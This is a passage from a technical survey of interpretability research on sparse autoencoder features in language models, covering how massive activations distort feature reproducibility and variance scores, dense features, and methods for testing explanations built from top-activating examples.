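The model receives a begin-of-text token before the first word of every text. This token has no content, yet features whose labels mention money, skincare and weight loss activate most strongly on it.

This can happen because, as shown earlier, long vectors have widely spread scores even on unrelated directions. Suppose an ordinary token's vector has a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.5 with the direction of a feature that matches its topic, giving a projection score of 5. Suppose also that the begin-of-text token has massive activations and a vector of length 1,000. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, its scores on unrelated directions have a standard deviation of 1,000/√4,096, or about 16, so it would score above 5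 on more than a third of them. Limiting how many features can be active at one token would reduce the number of features this token activates, but it could still be the top example for every feature that remained active.

The begin-of-text token has the same vector in every text, so the money feature's highest activation is 156.0 in every text in the corpus. A program that picked the ten texts with the highest activations would make an arbitrary choice. The "money" label presumably comes from the feature's much lower activations on ordinary words.

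Those lower activations seem to be the meaningful ones. When Ronge and colleagues amplified the money and weight-loss features, the model's output often changed in line with the labels, although it was somewhat more erratic than with other features. The extreme value therefore did not indicate what the features did.

The climate change feature has a different problem. If one token in 1,000 came from a passage about climate change, about 99.9 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature would come from elsewhere. The label might describe its strongest activations on ordinary text, but it can't describe when the feature is active. Ronge and colleagues looked for examples instead of taking a random sample, so their results don't show how common either problem is.

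### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Massive activations also affect which features an SAE learns. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten language models, including GPT-2 and models from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In the middle layers they studied, the first principal component (PC1) accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance, mainly because it separates the few tokens with massive activations from the rest.

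Most of these SAEs used the TopK design, which keeps the *k* highest feature activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. Delisle and Tan set *k* to 64. TopK limits how many features are active but doesn't penalise how large their activations are, so the SAE can reconstruct a value along PC1 in many equally good ways.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Let the horizontal axis be PC1, and let the input be (12, 0). An SAE with *k* = 2 could rebuild it in either of these ways:

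| | Feature directions | Activations | Reconstruction | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | (1, 0) | 12 | (12, 0) | 12 |
| Run B | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) | 10 and 10 | (6, 8) + (6, −8) = (12, 0) | 20 |

Both reconstructions are perfect and use no more than two features. In run B, the vertical parts of the two features cancel. With a third dimension, a run C could learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). A feature from run B and one from run C have a cosine of 0.36, and each has a cosine of 0.6 with run A's feature. A real activation space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions in which the extra parts can cancel, so two training runs are unlikely to end up using the same ones.

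Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same data from different random starting weights. They counted a feature as having a match if another run had a feature whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. They also ranked features by importance, which they measured as the increase in the language model's prediction error when a feature is set to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. The table gives the percentage of features with a match in another run:

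| Model | PC1's share of variance | 50 most important features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 39.5% | 66.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 6.0% | 62.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 87.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 92.0% | 58.1% |

In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. One would expect the opposite, because important features should be easier to find in every run.

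The features responsible are a small group, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, that each partly align with PC1 and together reconstruct it. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1 per cent of its active features, and at most 2.6 per cent of the tiles had a match. At GPT-2's tokens with very long vectors, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1, compared with about three at ordinary tokens. The same few tokens must therefore be among the strongest examples for many of these features.

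Tiles seem important because they depend on one another. If run B loses its first feature, the reconstruction becomes (6, −8). This halves its PC1 value and adds a value of −8 on an axis where the input was zero. To find out which error matters more, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each important feature at right angles to PC1. In GPT-2, this did 97.5 per cent as much damage as removing the whole feature. Most of the apparent importance therefore comes from the values off PC1 that no longer cancel when a tile is removed.

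The ranking also depends on what replaces the feature's activation. Delisle and Tan replaced each non-zero activation with another non-zero value of the same feature. In GPT-2, 83 per cent of the 50 most important features then had a match, so the instability largely disappeared, but in Pythia-1.4B only 27.5 per cent did. The instability therefore appears under more than one measure, but the figure of 47 out of 50 is specific to setting features to zero.

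### Penalising large activations

Run A has a total activation of 12 and run B has 20, so a penalty on total activation would favour run A. The original SAE design includes such a penalty. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with this design, at least 95 per cent of the 50 most important features had a match in every model they compared.

Adding the penalty to TopK had a similar effect. In GPT-2, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while the number of active features and the reconstruction error outside PC1 each changed by less than 1 per cent.

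With the penalty, the number of features partly aligned with PC1 rose from about 65 to about 1,300, and most of them now had matches in other runs. The penalty made different runs agree, but it didn't replace the tiles with one feature along PC1, as the two-dimensional example suggests it should. Delisle and Tan's proof that there are many perfect solutions covers an isolated signal along PC1, whereas real activations contain other information that the same features may help to reconstruct.

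### What the variance explained can hide

Researchers often judge an SAE by the fraction of activation variance its reconstructions explain. If PC1 accounts for nearly all the variance, an SAE can score very well while reconstructing the rest of the activation badly.

Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. Let u₁ be the fraction of the variance along PC1 that the SAE leaves unexplained, and let u_rest be the same fraction for the variance outside PC1. Because the two parts are at right angles, their squared errors add up, and the total fraction unexplained is

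u_total = w₁u₁ + (1 − w₁)u_rest.

In these SAEs, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3 per cent of the total error, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it and rearranging gives

u_rest / u_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁).

If PC1 has 90 per cent of the variance, the fraction unexplained outside PC1 is about 10 times the reported figure. If PC1 has 99 per cent, it is about 100 times. The measured ratios were within 0.2 per cent of this prediction:

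| Model | PC1's share | Total variance unexplained | Variance outside PC1 unexplained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96 per cent of the total variance, but a reconstruction that copied only PC1 would explain 99.89 per cent. The Qwen SAEs leave about 180 times less of the total variance unexplained than the Gemma-2-9B SAEs do, but they leave more of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

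The part outside PC1 matters because it contains nearly all the information about a text's content. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers to identify sentiment, news topics and emotions from Qwen's activations. Average accuracy was 86.2 per cent with the full activations, 86.3 per cent without PC1 and 38.7 per cent with PC1 alone. Random guessing would average about 35 per cent if the categories in each task were equally common.

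The language model still depends on PC1. Replacing PC1's value with a constant raised Qwen's average prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4, which fits the earlier results for massive activations.

### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan call their repair bypass. They subtract each activation vector's component along PC1, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the SAE's output before returning it to the language model. In the two-dimensional example, an input of (12, 3) would reach the SAE as (0, 3). The 12 would be added back afterward, so the SAE would need no features to rebuild it.

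In the models where the most important features had been unusually hard to reproduce, the share of the top 50 with a match in another run now ranged from 73 per cent in GPT-2 to 99.5 per cent in Qwen. The error outside PC1 also fell in every model tested, by 33.9 per cent in Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the others. The extra number that bypass uses per token isn't the main reason for the improvement, because with 63 features plus the PC1 value, Qwen kept over 99 per cent of the gain and three other models kept 68 to 80 per cent.

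A simpler option is to keep the existing SAE and exclude from the importance ranking every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This removed fewer than 4 per cent of the features, and between 77.5 and 96 per cent of the new top 50 had a match. It doesn't improve the reconstruction, but it needs no retraining.

The newly selected features also worked better in a grammar test. Delisle and Tan changed up to five features to make a model switch between "is" and "are", as if the subject had changed between singular and plural. Changing features from the original top 50 never produced the switch in any of the three models, while changing those from the filtered ranking produced it in 9.0 per cent of cases in GPT-2, 31.9 per cent in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2 per cent in Qwen. These rates are low, but they show that the original ranking had missed features with a specific effect.

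Neither method makes SAE features reproducible in general. Across all features, the share with a match stayed between 44 and 68 per cent with or without bypass. Removing PC1 mainly changes which features rank highest.

### Mixed interpretability scores

A feature can recur in every run without being easy to explain. To test this separately, Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature from texts that activated it, including both top examples and weaker ones. A second model used the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives average scores for the 100 most important features, before and after bypass:

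| Model | Qwen writes, Mistral predicts | Mistral writes, Qwen predicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 → 0.72 | 0.59 → 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.83 → 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.76 |

With bypass, scores rose in GPT-2, Qwen and all the Pythia models tested, but fell clearly in Llama-3.1-8B and slightly in Gemma-2-2B. The small rise in Gemma-2-9B could be due to chance.

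The gains mostly raised the important features to the level of ordinary ones. Randomly chosen features in GPT-2 already scored 0.75 before bypass when Qwen wrote the descriptions. The gains were smaller in a harder version of the test, where the inactive texts activated a similar feature. In that version, scores for GPT-2 and Qwen fell very slightly when Mistral wrote the descriptions.

The average interpretability score may fall in Llama because its tiles are active almost only at the begin-of-text token. A feature active only there is easy to describe and predict, so removing such features from the top 100 would lower the average even though they carry no information about the text's content. Delisle and Tan don't test this explanation. If it is right, a feature can get a high interpretability score merely by marking where a text begins.

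Bypass had little effect on how well small sets of features classified texts. With 20 features, average accuracy on four tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

### The Gemma exceptions and other limits

In the two Gemma models, the most important features were already more reproducible than the rest, and bypass had little effect. These models also had the lowest PC1 shares of the ten. This fits Delisle and Tan's account, but the Gemma models differ from the other eight in many ways besides PC1 share.

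A comparison within one model is better evidence. In the middle of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounted for 93 per cent of the variance, and bypass raised the share of the top 50 that had a match from 8 to 92 per cent. In the final layer, PC1 accounted for 11 per cent of the variance, and 96 per cent of the top 50 had a match without any repair.

Bypass worked less well in DINOv2-base, an image model. Without it, the SAEs left 1.3 per cent of the total variance unexplained but 34 per cent of the variance outside PC1. Bypass reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1 only to 33 per cent, and the share of all features with a match fell from 29 to 17 per cent. Adding registers, the blank tokens described earlier, reduced PC1's share of the variance from 96 to 4 per cent.

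Many published SAEs largely avoid the inflated variance score because their developers normalised the activations or left out certain tokens. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the fraction of variance unexplained outside PC1 was typically only 2 to 5 per cent higher than the fraction unexplained overall. For Gemma Scope 2, it was about 2.1 times the overall fraction.

### Dropping the extreme tokens

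If a few tokens cause the problem, an obvious remedy is to leave them out. Whether this works depends on where a model's massive activations occur. Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share of the variance again after excluding the first position in each text, and then after excluding other special tokens as well:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
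| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Skipping the first token is enough for GPT-2 and Llama but almost useless for Qwen and Pythia, where other tokens also have massive activations. Even in Llama, it works only if the text starts with the begin-of-text token. Without that token, the first principal component still explained 91 per cent of the variance with the first token skipped.

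A cutoff based on vector length doesn't require knowing where the extreme tokens are. Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs for newer Qwen models, uses such a filter during training, but its developers don't state the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on Qwen3-8B. In an early and a middle layer, every cutoff removed the same 0.8 per cent of activations because the extreme vectors were so much longer than the rest. The ratio of the fraction unexplained outside PC1 to the total fraction unexplained fell from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03.

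The choice of cutoff did matter in a later layer. Cutoffs of 5 and 10 times the median removed about 0.8 per cent of activations and reduced the ratio from about 4 to 1.09, while a cutoff of 20 times the median removed almost nothing and left the ratio at about 4.

An SAE trained on filtered activations also reconstructs the excluded tokens poorly. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 activations whose length was less than 10 times the median. On ordinary tokens, these SAEs were about as accurate as those with bypass. On all tokens, their total squared error was 3.5 times the variance of the activations, so replacing every vector with the average would have been more accurate.

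This could explain the values of 100 to 245 in Llama Scope. Ronge and colleagues write that all the training texts included the begin-of-text token, so they expected some response to it. But Delisle and Tan list Llama Scope among the SAEs that exclude start tokens. If the developers excluded them during training, the SAE was never trained to represent them, and the activation of 156.0 reflects the length of a vector unlike those it was trained on. Interpreting a feature's maximum activation therefore requires knowing which tokens its SAE was trained on.

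### Dense features with real functions

Features that are active on a large share of tokens are called dense, and some researchers have tried to eliminate them by changing how SAEs are trained. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many dense features represent something the language model uses. They studied features active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

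Their main evidence that these features aren't accidents of training is a retraining experiment. They took the dense features of one SAE, removed the subspace those features span from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on the result, which learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, the new SAE still learned many dense ones. The activations themselves must therefore contain something that leads SAEs to learn dense features.

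Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so if a direction takes both positive and negative values, the SAE needs one feature for each side. On most tokens, one of the two is active.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified several functions:

- Some features track position, such as the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text.
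- Some raise or lower the probability of next tokens that start with a particular letter. For one feature that was active on 16 per cent of tokens, 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R.
- Some help control how certain the model is about its next token.
- Some are active mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
- Some seem to follow whichever topic is current, so their meaning changes between texts.

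The features that follow the current topic are especially hard to explain from top examples. One pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers amplified one side of the pair and had a language model judge whether the new output was closer to examples of that side or the other. The model was unsure 4 per cent of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 71 per cent of the time when they came from other texts. A list of top examples from ten texts might show ten unrelated topics even though the feature has a consistent role within each text. The researchers acknowledge that these features could instead represent something general that is hard to put into words.

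The evidence that dense features have real functions is limited. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. The nearly constant features in Llama may differ from the paired ones, since a direction that switches between positive and negative values would seldom keep one feature active on 96 per cent of tokens. Some very frequent features in Gemma point in nearly the same direction as the constant vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction. The climate change feature might similarly help reconstruct an average shared by all tokens, but nobody seems to have tested this.

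### Where the two accounts agree

Delisle and Tan treat many PC1-related features as products of a particular training run, while Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue that dense features are real. They are mostly describing different features. GPT-2's tiles are active mainly at the 1.4 per cent of tokens with very long vectors, so most of them are probably far from dense. The two kinds of feature may overlap more in Qwen, where an average of 27 PC1-aligned features were active even at ordinary tokens.

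Both studies removed directions from the activations, trained new SAEs and found that the features largely disappeared, which indicates that the signal comes from the language model. But a real signal doesn't guarantee that each feature used to rebuild it is real. In the two-dimensional example, every run rebuilds the same value of 12 along PC1, but each can use features that the others lack. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues also note that dense features may cover the right set of directions without matching the individual directions the model uses.

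Both studies also found features aligned with PC1 in Gemma 2 2B. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that one pair of opposite features consistently aligned with most of PC1, whatever the size or sparsity of the SAE. Delisle and Tan found two strongly aligned features in their own SAE, and in every model that had such features, they recurred in every run. Neither study found a readable topic in PC1, so a feature can be stable and important to the model even if its top examples don't explain it.

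## Testing explanations built from top examples

An explanation of a unit implies predictions about its activation on new texts. If the unit responds to the months of the year, for example, its activation should be high on a text about March and low on one about tables. Most tests check such predictions, so the errors they can detect depend on the choice of texts.

### Scoring a description by simulation

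Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the explaining and the testing for the language model GPT-2 XL. They used GPT-4 in two roles, as "explainer" and as "simulator":

1. GPT-2 XL processes tens of thousands of short excerpts, and a program records each neuron's activation on every token.
2. The explainer sees the excerpts that activate a neuron most, along with the activations, and writes a short description.
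3. The simulator sees only the description and some excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
4. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all ten times too small score as well as exact ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a more direct score, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much GPT-2's output changes:

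score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation).

If the simulated activations change the output by 0.02 and the average changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. This score takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Testing an explanation requires choosing which excerpts to score it on. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. One solution, "top-and-random" scoring, uses five of the top excerpts and five random ones.

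OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was only 0.147.

Researchers can also raise the score without describing any neuron better, by changing the direction they describe. Bills and colleagues started with random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly generated a description, then adjusted the direction to better fit the simulated activations. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. Some directions in that layer are much easier to describe than its neurons, but the score doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses them.

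### Ten activations, two descriptions

The next table gives invented activations, spanning a unit's whole range, for ten texts. It also gives the activations a simulator might predict from two descriptions of the unit, "months" and "deadlines".

| Text | Real activation | Predicted from "months" | Predicted from "deadlines" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due in January | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Due by 1 March | 9 | 10 | 10 |
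| Due on Friday | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Due at noon | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Due next week | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Born in August | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Snow in April | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| June was hot | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| A red car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The wooden table | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a top-and-random test uses the first two texts and the last two. The descriptions "deadlines" and "months" make the same predictions for these four, and both score above 0.99. On all ten texts, "deadlines" scores 0.92 and "months" scores only 0.14.

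A few more random texts would be unlikely to reveal the problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as activating on "2000 and 2001". The test can catch this error only if one of its five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 does, the chance is about 0.05 per cent.

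EleutherAI, a research group, describes the same weakness as a bias towards recall. Recall is the share of activating texts that a description covers, and precision is the share of the texts it covers that activate the unit. For a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall but low precision. Simulation scoring tends to favour such broad descriptions.

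One remedy is to test explanations across the whole activation range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by an SAE feature's highest activation in each, with an extra bin for documents where the feature is inactive. A language model writes a description of the feature from examples in all the bins, then uses it to predict the bins of other documents. The description's score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual bins. A test like this would penalise the explanation "months" because it would lead the model to put "Due on Friday" in the lowest bin.

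People can also do this kind of test, though their ratings are noisy. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) used 180 inputs per neuron and three raters per input for a crowdsourced study of neuron explanations. With a budget of about $2.20 per neuron-explanation pair, the expected error in the resulting correlation was still 20 to 25 per cent.

### All and only the right words

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They interpreted each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all the words and phrases that fit it, and only on those. To test the "all" part, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. To test the "only" part, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description.

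Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the words that fitted a description failed to activate the neuron. For example, a neuron with the description "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the words that activated a neuron didn't fit its description. Descriptions assigned to neurons at random scored zero on a measure that combines precision and recall, so the real descriptions did contain information.

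This test is strict because any activation above zero counts as active. A description that was right about strong activations would have lower recall if the neuron was also weakly active on other words. The strict threshold can't explain the low precision, since words that fit the description should have activated the neuron at least weakly. Among these 300 neurons, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the new ones. The original scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation, but a researcher still couldn't use them to pick out the best descriptions in this group.

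### Four scores instead of one

A single score doesn't show what is wrong with a description. In FADE, Puri and colleagues use four:

- **Clarity** tests whether new text written to fit the description activates the unit more than ordinary text does.
- **Responsiveness** tests whether natural texts that express the concept activate the unit more than natural texts that don't.
- **Purity** tests whether the concept is present in most of the texts that activate the unit strongly.
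- **Faithfulness** tests whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If *p* is the share of pairs in which the text with the concept has a higher activation than the text without it, the score is |2*p* − 1|. It is 0 if the concept makes no difference and 1 if it separates the two groups completely. Purity is the average precision of a ranking by activation, which is the mean of the precision values at each text with the concept.

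In the invented table, "deadlines" scores 1 for both responsiveness and purity, while "months" scores 0.28 for responsiveness and 0.74 for purity. The purity score for "months" is higher because average precision gives most weight to the top of the ranking, where both texts mention a month. A random ranking of these ten texts would have a purity of about 0.6 on average.

Different errors produce different patterns of scores. One unit responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high, but its clarity was low because most new sentences about belts didn't activate it. Another unit responded to "each" and also to many unrelated words, which lowered its clarity and purity.

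Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 randomly chosen units from one layer in each setting. The table gives averages for Gemma 2 2B. Two rows are for SAEs with about 16,000 features, and one of those rows is based on descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring neural networks.

| Units and descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, MaxAct* | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
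| 16,000-feature SAE, MaxAct* | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 65,000-feature SAE, MaxAct* | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 16,000-feature SAE, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

SAE features were purer than neurons but had lower clarity. Puri and colleagues found a group of features whose descriptions were roughly right but too imprecise for a language model to write text that activated them. The larger SAE scored worse on every measure, perhaps because its features divide concepts more finely and so need more exact descriptions.

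The faithfulness scores of neurons and SAE features are harder to compare. For neurons, the test multiplies the existing activation, which has little effect if that activation is close to zero. For SAE features, it sets the activation to multiples of the highest value found in the dataset. This is a much larger change, which could explain part of the gap between the scores of 0.01 for neurons and 0.17 for SAE features.

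In FADE, Puri and colleagues also examined simulation scores for one set of neuron descriptions in a Llama model. The 10 per cent of descriptions with the best scores had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, and lower purity. A model fine-tuned to get high simulation scores wrote these descriptions, so the scores might be more closely related to these measures for other descriptions.

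### Bad descriptions and unreliable features

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing the parts and checking the descriptions. When a check fails, the error could be in either of the first two steps. For example, the description of an SAE feature may be wrong, or it may fit the feature's examples while the feature fails to activate on many similar texts.

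In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these possibilities by leaving out the description. They give a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature, including its top ten, and ask for ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically written description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this was because some descriptions were too general.

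In a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 could be due to chance, because each sensitivity score is based on only ten texts. A feature that activates on 80 per cent of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 3 per cent of the time. It would score 0.2 or less fewer than once in 10,000 times, so chance can't explain the 23.

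Poor writing by the language model doesn't seem to explain the failures either. People rated 79 per cent of a sample of 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from real examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate it.

An SAE can produce insensitive features if one concept includes another. Training rewards the SAE for using few features at once, so a "maths" feature may be inactive on texts about algebra if a separate "algebra" feature is active there. The top examples of the "maths" feature would all be about maths, so they wouldn't reveal that it misses texts about algebra.

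Tian and colleagues found that most of the features they tested were sensitive, but they tested only 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled. They left out features too rare to provide 15 examples and those that often became inactive when the excerpts were shortened. The results may not apply to features that are rare or depend on a long context.

### Human judgements of neurons and dictionary directions

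The evidence from human participants concerns image networks. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) collected 16,835 responses from 481 participants in three online experiments. They compared neurons with directions from a dictionary, which is a set of directions learned from a layer's activations. An SAE is one way to learn a dictionary, but they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in the directions or their activations.

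The task was much like Zimmermann and colleagues' test of image models, except that participants had to choose the new image that shared a visual pattern with the strongly activating ones. For neurons, the strongly activating images came from the top 150 in ImageNet's validation set. Each participant saw only neurons or only dictionary directions.

Participants found the shared pattern more reliably for dictionary directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet50 looked more interpretable than VGG16, an older image classifier, only when the comparison used dictionary directions.

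Colin and colleagues also controlled for what they call a semantic confound in the earlier version of this task. Presumably, participants could choose the right image by its subject without recognising the pattern that activated the unit. The experiments still measure how coherent a unit's top images are. They support learning directions over interpreting individual neurons, but they don't cover lower activations.

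### Does a description hold on a new corpus?

None of these tests shows whether a description would hold on a different kind of text. FADE draws the texts for its descriptions and its evaluations from separate parts of the Pile, so the evaluation texts are new but come from the same mix of sources. Tian and colleagues tested new texts, but a language model wrote them to resemble the original examples. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test in which descriptions of SAE features are written from one corpus and scored on another. This is a serious gap because the apparent meaning of BERT's neurons often changed between corpora.

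The closest evidence is about features rather than descriptions of them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, and tested them on kinds of data not used in the search. Some features worked well on all of these, but the standard search didn't find them. A feature that generalises therefore may not be the one that looks best on the original data.

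Testing descriptions directly would be fairly easy. A researcher could write them from one corpus, then score them on unseen texts from that corpus and from a second one. Both sets should contain the same mix of high, medium and zero activations. Otherwise the score could fall only because the feature is rarer in the second corpus.

### Absent concepts

Some units are more active when a concept is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. A network can produce this effect with one positive and one negative weight. Suppose a neuron's activation is

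max(0, red fur − 2 × spaniel snout).

A dog with red fur of strength 3 and no spaniel snout gives an activation of 3. Adding a spaniel snout of strength 1 lowers the activation to 1. Such a neuron could help a classifier tell Irish setters from spaniels.

If a neuron responds to red-furred dogs but is inhibited by spaniel snouts, its top images would show red-furred dogs without spaniel snouts. Most images of red-furred dogs have no spaniel snout anyway, so a neuron that ignored snouts could have almost the same top images. Activation maximisation has the same problem, because the input that activates the neuron most also has no spaniel snout.

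Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to search for the input that minimises the neuron's activation, measured before the network sets negative values to zero. The other is to use attribution, which estimates how much each part of an image raises or lowers an output. Researchers usually explain the "Irish setter" output using images of Irish setters, which don't contain spaniel snouts. Applying attribution to images of other dogs can show that a spaniel's snout lowers the output.

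According to Hesse and colleagues, ImageNet classifiers use the absence of concepts, and taking this into account makes it easier to remove a network's biases. However, their definition is broad. Under superposition, many concepts will slightly lower a given neuron's activation. By this definition, the neuron encodes the absence of all of them, whether or not the network uses the effect.

### The cause of an activation

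A pattern in the top examples may also accompany the cause of the activation without being the cause. In the invented table, the two highest texts mention a month, but the deadline activates the unit. Changing one thing at a time would reveal this. Replacing "January" with "Friday" lowers the activation from 10 to 7, while a text with a month but no deadline reaches 2 at most.

Such edits are harder to make in photographs. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show two SAE features that are active in the same places on nearly the same images. One represents whether a pattern is present, and the other represents how dense it is. To tell such features apart, the researchers change one feature's activation inside an image model and decode the altered activations back into a picture.

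They then tested whether these pictures help someone predict activations. They gave a language model that can read images various kinds of evidence about a feature and had it choose which of two new images activated the feature more. The two images were generally similar but differed greatly in how strongly they activated the feature. The table shows accuracy averaged over four datasets and two image models. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

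| Evidence about the feature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written description based on top images | 63.6% |
| Top images | 66.8% |
| Top images and altered pictures | 67.5% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 71.7% |
| All three kinds of image | 72.7% |

Adding altered pictures to the top images helped in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model, but the average gain was less than one percentage point. Ordinary low-activation images helped in all eight and raised accuracy by five points. The task may undervalue these interventions, though, because it only involves judging which images activate a feature. The written descriptions did worst, so summarising the top images in words seems to lose information.

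For language models, the CircuitLens method by Golimblevskaia and colleagues instead traces the causes of a feature's activation inside the network. It finds the earlier tokens that contributed most through attention and hides the other tokens from the model that writes the description. It also groups the texts by which parts of the network contributed. A feature with two separate causes therefore gets two descriptions, which the method then combines.

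### Effects on later computation

Top examples show what comes before an activation, but not what the network does with it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. Its top examples would be the same whether later layers use the activation to start the next word with a capital letter or to help count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons in GPT-2 have the effects their descriptions imply. For a neuron with the description "years", they would give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt with a different year. If the neuron carries the information about the year, the model's answer should change to match. They found no evidence of such effects in the neurons they tested. The neurons may still have a role, because a network may spread information about a year over many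 neurons, and changing one may not be enough to change the answer.

A feature's weights can show some of its effects without any examples. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, take the dot product of a feature's decoder direction with the vector the model uses to score each next token. The highest results show which tokens the feature makes more likely. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, these tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". The same calculation with the feature's encoder direction and the model's input vectors shows which tokens tend to activate the feature.

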